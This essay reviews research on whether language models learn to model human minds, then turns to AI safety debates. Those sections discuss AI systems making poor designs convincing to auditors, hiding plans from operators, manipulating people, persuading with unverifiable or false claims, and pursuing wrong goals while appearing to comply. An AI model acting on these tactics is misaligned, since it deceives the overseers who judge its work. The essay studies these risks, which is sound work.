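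Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose the expected word in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, did so in only 20 to 30 percent of games in the second situation. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini did poorly unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. The players' most common mistake in that situation was to choose a word from their own profession, as if the other player knew their job. This resembles the bias that Wang and Leslie found in people.

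There are two reasons to be cautious about Gemini's success. It generated the word lists itself, which may have made the intended choice easier for it to find. Each model also played with a copy of itself, so it could succeed by simulation in Goldman's sense, a method that might fail with a different partner.

### How the ability appears during training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points in its training, so researchers can go back and test earlier stages of its development, which they can't do with a child. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used such copies from two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. In one of their 192 stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The model must complete "David thinks the wine is in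 the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the garage and the fridge.

The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, performed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining, after processing orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. A four-year-old who passes Sally's test has learned from far less language, so she must be getting something from her genes, her own wants or her life among people that these models did not get from text.

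The 13-billion-parameter model is a fair one to examine because it was among the best of the 41 open models that Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. At first sight, it developed in a sensible order, learning to report where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story before it learned to report what David believed.

But the model did not track the story reliably. During pretraining, it did better than chance on David's false belief only when the sentence contained "thinks". That word also led it to predict that David would be wrong even when he had watched Marta move the wine. It even tended to answer that Marta thought the wine was in the garage, although she had moved it herself. It also could not reliably identify who had originally put the wine in the garage. If a child gave these answers, an experimenter would suspect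 that the child had not followed the story.

A likely explanation is that the model learned a pattern in how people write, either alongside or instead of learning to track who saw what. Writers tend to use "thinks" when someone may be wrong, and seldom write "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" when it is there. Training the model to follow instructions after pretraining improved its answers when the sentence did not contain "thinks", but did not remove the word's effect.

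*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the same family of models. Small OLMo 2 models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, while larger models did better on false beliefs. The models learned grammar much earlier in training than they learned to handle false beliefs. The paper suggests retraining models on text with every standard false-belief story removed, to show how much their success depends on having read those stories. These models are small by current standards, so their failures are little evidence of what the largest models can do. But they do show that a general learner can pass a false-belief test well before it has a coherent picture of who knows what.

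### Looking inside the models

Researchers can examine a language model far more closely than a brain. They can read the activity of every unit, change it and see how that affects the model's answer. They can therefore ask whether a model tracks beliefs with dedicated components or with ones it also uses for other tasks.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, keeps track of what characters believe. In each story, two characters each act on an object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model in effect labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the matching labels together at the word for the drink. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model looks back for where the labels for Bob and the bottle are stored together,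 and retrieves "beer". If the story says that Carla can see Bob, another label links her to him, which lets the model use his actions to answer questions about her beliefs. The researchers checked these steps by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another and seeing whether the answer changed as they predicted.

Most of this is general record-keeping that would work equally well for working out which key opens which door. The label for who can see whom is closer to a social component. It resembles the simple early system that Apperly and Butterfill propose for infants, and should likewise have trouble with cases where someone is mistaken about identity.

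A second approach is to damage the model. Yuheng Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, looked for the parameters that mattered most to theory-of-mind questions. Disturbing as few as 0.001 percent of a model's parameters made its answers much worse. But the damage also impaired the model's general understanding of language and its ability to find information in a passage, and the parameters were closely tied to how the model tracks word order. The result therefore does not show that these parameters form a module for social understanding, even though theory-of-mind answers depend on them.

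Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, borrowed their method from brain scanning. They gave 20 models stories based on Saxe and Kanwisher's, including stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs, as well as material on games and moral judgement. They identified the units whose responses differed most between stories about minds and comparison stories, and switched off these units, which made up at most 1 percent of the total. As a control, they also switched off an equal number of units that responded similarly to both kinds of story.

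Switching off the "mind" units lowered scores on theory-of-mind questions more than switching off the comparison units did. It also lowered scores on pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint, but it caused no clear loss on tests of grammar and basic inference. This suggests that models use some of the same components to understand characters and speakers. Results from 48 models are consistent with this. Models that did well on theory of mind tended to do well on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

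The evidence for a specifically social system is weaker. The researchers could not show that pragmatics was damaged more than general language. In selected models, switching off the "mind" units hurt performance at tracking objects moved between boxes about as much as it hurt performance on questions about minds. Apperly's patients showed a similar pattern, failing both belief and photograph tests.

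So training on text has not clearly given these models a separate system for minds, although the network that Dobs and colleagues trained developed separate systems for faces and objects. Perhaps minds are harder to separate from other subjects in text than faces are from objects in pictures. Switching off whole groups of units is also a crude method that could miss a small social component among general ones.

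### Predicting what real people choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to predict the behavior of real people rather than story characters, whose actions an author decides. They used data from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They rewrote each person's session as a text transcript of the instructions, choices and results. To create their model, Centaur, they trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to predict the choices, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

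The researchers tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held back from training. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models psychologists designed for particular tasks. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent (exp(−0.44) = 0.64), while 0.58 and 0.56 correspond to about 56 and 57 percent. Centaur's gain is modest, and Llama came close to the specialised models without any training on the experiments.

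Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that differed from those in its training data. One gave a familiar task a new story, with flying carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options instead of two, and a third tested a kind of logical reasoning absent from the training data.

The held-back participants resembled the people Centaur had learned from and had mostly done the same experiments. Predicting unfamiliar populations is harder. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to a survey of values with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). That model is now old, but the cause probably remains, since some societies write far more of the available text than others.

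Tests on individuals have given mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Given only basic facts such as age and sex, it scored about 70 percent.

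In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to detailed earlier surveys, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the correlation between people and their twins averaged only about 0.2, and the twins differed from one another less than the people did.

The two studies measured different things. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone will be 80 percent accurate without using any information about individuals. Predicting the same answer for everyone doesn't raise a correlation, which depends on predicting how people differ. Language models seem to have learned a good deal about what people usually do and much less about how individuals differ.

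### Does predicting people mean understanding them?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people choose, and the same method could fit data that have nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's choices is evidence of what a system does, not how it does it. Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction for theory of mind.

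Other critics have looked for cases where the difference shows. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests it relied on other patterns in the transcript. A defender could reply that if the transcript shows someone ignoring an order, a good predictor should expect them to keep ignoring it.

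Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) had Centaur generate whole sessions, with each choice based on Centaur's own earlier choices instead of a real person's. Its behaviour then diverged systematically from people's. A model that predicts only the next choice gets a correction after every step, because the transcript supplies the person's actual choice. It can score well by relying on people's tendency to repeat themselves.

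Suppose the walker on the path has turned left to the café every morning for a month. A model that has only learned her habit and a model that represents her as wanting coffee will both correctly predict another left turn. If the café moves to the right-hand path and she knows it, the first model will still predict left, while the second will predict right. Good predictions in familiar circumstances therefore show that a general learner can pick up patterns in behaviour. To show that it has also learned something about the reasons behind them, it has to predict correctly when circumstances change in ways its data did not cover. Even then, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, prediction alone would not determine what she wants.

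## Could an AI master engineering without learning to predict people?

Language models learn to predict people because people wrote their training text, much of it about one another. An AI that learned only from equations, materials and simulated machines would have far less opportunity to learn this. Some AI safety researchers would prefer such a system, because an AI that cannot predict people would struggle to deceive them. Others doubt that anyone could build one, or that it would be very useful.

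### A design that looks good

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine asking a highly capable AI to design a new city's public transport. The operators first test the AI on invented cities. It produces sensible-looking routes, with arguments and figures to support them, and the operators have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an engineering AI more if it had no human model, meaning no internal representation of how people think, choose or judge. Its operators can judge a design only by how good it looks to them. An AI that doesn't know what impresses people will mostly produce good-looking designs by producing good ones, but one that can predict the operators' judgement could also win their approval by making a poor design convincing.

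Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and the judges approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the judges, they might approve only 10 percent of the bad ones, so an approved design would have a 0.9 probability of being good (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05)). If the system makes all its designs appeal to the judges, they might approve 90 percent of the bad ones too. The probability would then be 0.5, the same as before the judges evaluated the design.

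One reply is that a system which understands people may also understand better what they need from a bus network. If 90 percent of its designs are good, a design the judges approve is again good with probability 0.9. But that confidence comes entirely from trusting the system beforehand, because the inspection adds no evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep an "independent audit", in which the inspection does provide evidence.

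Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing the human model would not make the audit fully independent, because operators who keep adjusting a system until they find no more flaws will tend to end up with flaws they cannot see. They expect this pressure to be weaker, though, because it acts only between rounds of testing and not throughout the system's own search for a design.

### Bugs and manipulation

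They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. Accidentally reversing the goal of a puzzle-solving system would make it fail at puzzles, but the same mistake in a system that aims at what people want would make it pursue what they most want to avoid. If a system accurately represents people's values and acts on them, an extortionist could also try to influence it by threatening what people value.

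A good psychological model would make it much easier for an AI to get around its operators, because the AI could work out which mistakes they tend to make and how they would react to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that only a small change would turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them.

Their last two concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop parts that seek goals of their own. They think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

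### STEM AI and the visible plotter

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal of this kind called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modeling anything else.

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, suggested that developers might get a superhuman engineer that was "sub-chimpanzee" at predicting how others react to its actions, if they avoided training that rewards modelling agents who model other agents. Predicting human writing rewards this, and games among artificial agents might too. Yudkowsky was discussing how an AI might come to hide its plans, which requires predicting how people will react to what they see it doing. He thought an AI would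 learn to predict those reactions sooner with such training.

Yudkowsky did not think an AI would be safe just because it had not learned to predict people. He expected such a system, by default, to plot openly to kill its operators. Its ignorance of people would give them a warning, but they would have to act on it. He expected them to train the system until the plots disappeared and then assume they had solved the problem. He predicted that the plotting would return when the system faced harder problems than those in its training. He also doubted that not training a general intelligence to predict people would reliably stop it from working out how they think.

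### The difficulties its supporters concede

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI without a human model is hard to use well. Someone has to turn a vague wish, such as "a good bus network", into a precise goal, and precise goals usually leave out something people care about. A system that models people could fill in some of the gaps. Without one, people would have to work out the whole goal themselves, or use other systems that don't model people.

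Information about people is also hard to exclude. A transport problem inherently involves people, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to do some tasks well. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They suggest that developers should choose early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all, and that researchers had neglected the second option.

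### Garrabrant and Shah

Scott Garrabrant defended the idea in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. They agreed that some tasks encourage a system to model people more than others do. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Garrabrant was not sure that avoiding human models was safer, only that its risks were different enough to deserve study.

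He had also changed his main reason for wanting to avoid them. He now stressed that overseers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw little hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He hoped that people could inspect a system's reasoning, test it on difficult cases and correct it when it reasoned badly. But he came to accept during the conversation that judging how a system reached an answer in physics teaches it a good deal about how people think, while judging only whether the answer is right may reveal little about them. Oversight of reasoning, one of the main tools for making an AI safe, therefore tends to give the AI a model of people.

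They also differed over whether the alternative could work. Shah said he would probably bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without having it learn how from people. The system would have to discover good reasoning through something like evolution, and he thought learning from humans would be much easier. Herrmann and colleagues similarly think children acquire most of their technical abilities through social learning. Garrabrant replied that people may have less to teach about good reasoning than Shah supposed. But he accepted that a system that found its own way to reason might be alien and hard to understand.

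Shah thought STEM AI might be the less risky choice for a system somewhat more capable than people, but much more frightening for one far more capable. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources. That would give it a reason to learn about the people who controlled them, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant answered that people should rely on such a system only long enough to do something useful. Shah guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

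### Would it learn about people anyway?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has argued that switching off an AI's social module would not be enough to keep it from learning about people. The AI would still need a general ability to learn skills that nobody built in, such as repairing a machine that hasn't been invented yet, and it could use that ability to learn about people too. It would have a reason to, because influencing people helps with almost any goal.

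Byrnes thinks some autistic people do something similar. In his opinion, which he calls controversial, they learn to deal with others using the same general intelligence they would use to learn to fix a car engine, while other people also rely on social instincts. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, offers what he calls a half-educated guess about how this might happen in autistic people. He supposes that in most people, making someone smile automatically strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so social skill builds up without effort. If that signal is weak in autistic people, they have to work out social rules deliberately and memorise them. An advanced AI might do the same and, unlike a person, might be able to rewrite its own habits directly.

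The analogy assumes that these autistic people lack a social mechanism that others have, which neither the false-belief tests nor the studies of compensation have established. Even if they do lack one, they still have human bodies and human wants, so they can partly understand others by drawing on their own experience. An AI that had never been hungry or feared embarrassment could not simulate people in Goldman's sense.

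Autistic people also have a strong motive to learn to predict other people, who control their schooling and jobs and often penalise social mistakes. By contrast, a program that calculates the shapes of molecules gains nothing from understanding its operators. Byrnes's argument applies to systems that pursue goals in the world and could achieve more of them by influencing people. It is plausible for those systems, but it depends on people being useful to them and hardly needs the example of autism.

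Autistic people also get years of practice. They can try a joke, see it fail and try another. A system confined to a simulation would have no one to practise on, and its first attempts to deceive someone might give it away. Theory can replace some practice. In a discussion of Ruthenis's idea, one participant pointed out that autistic mathematicians may dislike lying but can solve logic puzzles about liars. Still, holding a convincing conversation with a suspicious engineer takes much more than solving such puzzles.

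The most important difference may be access to data. Two readers told Byrnes they had built their models of people this way. One had searched through scientific, historical and economic literature, and the other had mostly asked their parents and other kind people to explain. Both learned from what others had said or written about people.

Most of the older Nicaraguan signers at first failed a false-belief task, which shows that motive and long practice may not be enough without such explanations. A far more capable learner might need less help, but the signers' case suggests that withholding data about people would do more to keep an AI from learning to predict them than disabling a social component would.

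Byrnes also considers keeping an AI from learning about people, but he thinks it would be hard to stop that information from leaking in, and he does not know what useful thing such an AI could do. He would rather work on the AI's motives, with a detector that interrupts the system whenever it thinks about manipulating someone. He expects that researchers could build a detector that mostly works, but he thinks one that always works may be impossible.

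### What existing systems show

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It needs no model of people, and Shah cites it as proof that AI can do some science without one. Garrabrant's example is the board game Go, which a program can master by playing against itself.

In both cases, people had already turned the task into a well-defined problem. For AlphaFold, they decided that protein shapes were worth predicting and chose a measure of success. AlphaFold cannot choose a disease to work on or switch to designing a bridge. The general systems that are strong in engineering are language models, which learned from human writing. That may be partly because human writing is plentiful and contains a lot of engineering, so their existence does not prove that a general engineer has to learn this way.

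If engineering and social understanding depend on the same general ability, language models that are better at one should also be better at the other. Several studies have found that a single factor, much like *g* in people, accounts for most of the differences between models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that such a factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the general factor explained 65.6 percent.

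*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how this factor changed over time. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length, it explained 64 percent. The drop might suggest that abilities are becoming less correlated, but the later group contained only four models. The factor also partly reflects progress over time, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything.

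Krakauer's tests covered technical and academic skills. They show that models good at programming tend to be good at mathematics, but not that these models understand people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant. It tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions in 20 datasets, on matters such as moral dilemmas and economic choices. A perfect prediction scored 100, and treating every answer as equally likely scored 0. The best model scored about 41.

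For eight of the models, they compared these scores with results on academic tests. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, which is wide because there were so few models.

| Test | Subject | Correlation with predicting people | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions from many academic fields | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 0.86 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
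| AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.89 |

The ability to predict people seems to correlate with broad knowledge, and perhaps less with mathematical skill. Making models larger improved their predictions, but giving them more time to reason did not. This fits the idea that models learn about people by absorbing many facts about them. The results are also consistent with a system being excellent at mathematics but poor at predicting people, although eight models are too few to establish that.

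In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play characters in invented social scenes, such as a café meeting between two friends whose careers have diverged. Trained judges compared the models' replies in pairs. Some models did much worse than others that matched them in science and programming, and the researchers conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to problem-solving.

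That goes too far, since they support it with two pairs of models and give no overall correlation for this comparison. Their ranking puts several of the smallest models at the bottom and leading commercial models at the top, which suggests that general ability does help. A more cautious conclusion is that two models with similar technical skills can differ a good deal in how they treat people.

Social skill seems to have several parts in machines, as it may in humans. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that nine leading models were good at recognising emotions but did not always respond well to them. These skills did not improve uniformly with general intelligence or model size. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, found that models better at understanding a social situation were usually better at acting in it, though the ranking was reversed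 for some models.

All of these models learned from human text, so their scores cannot show how a system trained without it would perform. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI need not have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and may be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Training methods could produce this kind of unevenness. Knight Lee's short forum post *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (2024) points out that developers can check an engineering solution quickly, but may have to wait years to find out whether a strategy was wise. An AI might therefore improve faster at engineering, although Lee adds that it could make up for poor judgement by thinking for longer.

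### Persuasion without much psychology

If an AI could influence people only by understanding them well, keeping it ignorant of them would be a strong protection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that such understanding is necessary. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved people's opinions than an unrelated chat did.

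| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and researched them for about eight hours. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

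The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

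Earlier studies found similar results, though not consistently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which factual detail increased an AI's persuasiveness far more than tailoring messages to the individual did. But it also describes a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

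So an AI may be able to change someone's mind without a detailed model of that person. An AI that designed transport networks and knew nothing about psychology could still give its judges more figures than they could check, and they might approve a bad network as a result. That weakens Kumar and Garrabrant's hope that an audit would stay independent if the system had no human model. But the AI in these experiments had learned from human writing what an argument looks like, and researchers had instructed it to persuade. Even at human speed, it matched coached champions. The experiments therefore cannot show how persuasive a system would be without any human model.

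The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again 5 to 10 months later. A lasting change of opinion might take repeated conversations, but a single approval is enough to start building a transport system.

### Leaving people out of the data

Developers can shape what a model knows by removing topics from its training text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers tried to remove documents containing knowledge related to biological threats, using a classifier to find them, so that the model would durably lack this knowledge but otherwise know as much as before. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that careful document filtering is highly effective at suppressing abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

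Neither paper tries to remove knowledge of people, which would be much harder. A developer can discard documents about growing a dangerous virus and lose little that a bridge designer would use. But people appear in almost all writing. Investigators explain in accident reports what the operator thought a warning light meant, and programmers leave comments in code warning that users will press a button twice. Removing every such document would also remove much of the engineering knowledge.

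A filter could instead remove individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so that it deletes the comment about impatient users but keeps the code. The code would still ignore the second press, and a capable reader might work out why. *Shaping capabilities* also notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. A model may learn from thousands of traces combined, even if each looks harmless in its own document.

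Kumar and Garrabrant suggest avoiding human text and training an AI in computer-generated virtual worlds. That would remove most traces of people from the training data, but also most of what people have written about engineering. The AI would have to rediscover that knowledge, which is the difficulty Shah raised. It would also start learning about people as soon as it began working for them, because every request and correction contains information about whoever sent it.

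### How much of engineering is about people?

Besides solving equations, engineers have to find out what a client needs, predict how people will use the result and work with colleagues who know different things. These tasks require very different amounts of knowledge about people.

| Task | What the engineer has to know about people |
|---|---|
| Choose a beam that will carry a given load | Nothing |
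| Design a footbridge that stays steady under a crowd | How people walk, and how they adjust when the ground moves |
| Plan bus routes and fares | Where people want to go, and how far they will walk to save money |
| Design a warning light | What an operator will think it means |
| Agree on requirements with a client | What this client wants, including what she has forgotten to mention |

For the footbridge, an AI could treat walkers as moving weights, without representing their beliefs or desires. For the buses, it could use statistics on past journeys, but these might mislead it if a new line changed people's habits. Designing the warning light requires something like the reasoning tested by the false-belief task, since the designer has to foresee that an operator may think a valve is closed when it is open. Yudkowsky's proposal might allow even this, since his engineer needs to be bad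 at predicting how people react to the AI itself, not how they walk or read a dial. But it is unclear how training could keep these abilities apart, because an AI that can work out what an operator believes about a valve has most of what it needs to work out what the operator believes about the AI.

A human team could do the parts of the job that involve people and give the AI only exact specifications, such as loads, dimensions and tolerances. The AI could then master a large part of engineering without predicting anyone, much as AlphaFold does in biology. This would be slower and would depend on the team leaving out nothing important. A competitor could save time by letting its AI talk to the client directly, and that AI would soon start learning to predict the client.

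## Does an AI that models human goals thereby serve them?

An AI that talks to a client will learn a lot about what she wants, but it may still not design the bridge she wants. Like the burglar and the psychopathic prisoners, it could understand people without caring about them. An AI knows someone's goal if it can predict or describe what she wants. Whether or not it feels anything, it cares about the goal, in the sense that matters here, if the goal helps determine what it does, even when another action would earn it a higher score.

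### The genie that knows

Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device that brings about whatever future its user specifies. A man wants to save his mother from a burning building, but he specifies only that she get further from its centre, and throwing her out of the building would satisfy that wish. The device also has a button for users who regret a wish, but it avoids any future in which someone presses the button, so a burning beam falls on the man as he reaches for it.

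The device understands nothing, so one might expect an intelligent machine to do better. Richard Loosemore, a critic of Yudkowsky, argued that an AI would be too confused to be dangerous if it couldn't tell making people happy from putting them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in 2013 that "the genie knows, but doesn't care". *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes the same position, in which the AI would understand people's protests and know that its programmers now considered the goal a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had built it to want what its programmers want.

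Bensinger argues that programmers cannot rely on telling an AI to do what they mean, because they have to give it its goal before it is clever enough to understand them. If they tell it to adopt good values once it is able to, they must also give it some way to recognise good values. If they get that wrong, the AI will pursue the wrong thing even if it later understands their mistake perfectly. MIRI's researchers compare this with how people have learned that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction but have not concluded that they should stop using contraceptives.

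Bensinger's argument shows that an AI can know what people want without being motivated to do it, but not how often this will happen. He was also thinking of programmers who write a goal in code, whereas language models learn a great deal about what people mean before anyone trains them to be helpful.

### Barnett's challenge

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He accepted that they had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. But they had also said it would be hard to specify a function that gives every outcome roughly the value an ordinary person would give it. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods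 the room.

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people intend and gives reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome is good. A system's understanding of human values would not help developers specify a goal if its answers were deceptive or it gave none. Because GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, developers could use a later model's answers as another system's goal. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

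Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks it is much harder to get the full complexity of human wishes into a system's preferences than into its predictions. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might need them, but the lack of them is not the main obstacle to building it.

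A defender of Barnett can say that developers no longer have to spell out the complexity, because "do what the language model calls good" is a short instruction. One critic answered that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger would lack context and a language model could be part of the system. But the more a system knows, the easier it is to specify any goal in terms of that knowledge, including bad goals such as "whatever the judges will approve". Developers therefore still need training that favours the good goal.

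Bensinger thinks goals are harder to correct than beliefs. Almost any training will expose bad reasoning, because it causes mistakes on many kinds of task, but a system with the wrong goal may make no mistakes at all. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes making diamonds is the best way to get to do that, it will make them as well as an AI that wanted to. Critics replied that developers control the training and can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise wrong answers. That works for conduct developers can recognise as bad, but this AI is doing what they want, so they have nothing to penalise.

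Barnett's narrower claim still holds despite these replies. Developers can now get a usable description of what people value, something they once expected to be hard. Giving a system that description as its goal is riskier than asking it for advice, because the system could exploit mistakes in the description, just as it could exploit the judges' mistakes about a bus network.

### How a brain might come to care

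People come to care about one another, and Byrnes has tried to explain how. He divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the learning part starts with almost no knowledge and learns about the world from experience. The genome specifies the circuits of the steering part, such as those that make eating rewarding when the body is short of food. His account is compatible with Heyes's view that people learn the concept of belief. If Byrnes is right, the innate social machinery mostly shapes what people want, which false-belief tasks don't measure.

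His main example, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), is the desire for others to like and admire us. He thinks it is innate because very young children crave admiration, and adults enjoy it even when it does them no good. He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The desire also varies a lot between people, as sensitivity to hunger does, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a young child has already learned that her parents' approval brings comfort, and people often keep habits that are no longer useful.

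An innate drive of this kind would have to respond to things the genome can't specify in advance. Suppose a man hears Rita, an acquaintance, make a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. He understands the remark through patterns of activity in his cortex that acquired their meaning during his life. The genome can't wire the thought "Rita thinks I'm stupid" to a circuit for feeling disliked, because it can't specify which neurons will represent that thought. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

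Geese solve a simpler version of the problem of connecting something learned to innate drives. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains a second circuit to recognise the particular object in view. On this account, the training then stops, and the second circuit keeps a fixed connection to the gosling's innate drives.

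Byrnes sketches a more flexible mechanism for detecting people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Innate detectors for faces, voices and the way people move trigger a signal that another person is present. A learning circuit picks up which cortical patterns tend to accompany it, so that thinking about someone can also trigger the signal. But the circuit must learn from the right thoughts. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, they should learn to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the innate spider detector forces their attention onto the spider, and that the circuit learns only while their attention is there.

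The drive also has to respond to what Rita feels. A man who winces at the thought of being punched in the stomach will wince slightly at the thought of Rita being punched there, because the two thoughts share some neurons. Byrnes suggests that the signal for another person briefly cuts off the man's attention to his own body. Any feeling that registers at that moment is then probably his guess at Rita's, and an innate circuit can respond to it without decoding anything else he knows about her.

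If a man likes Rita, an innate circuit for responding to other people's feelings makes her pleasure rewarding to him, so he wants her to be happy. Byrnes thinks the circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Rita is often thinking about him. Her pleasure at those moments is often about him, so the circuit also makes him want her to like him. If he hates her, the circuit makes her suffering rewarding instead, so even an innate circuit of this kind doesn't guarantee kindness.

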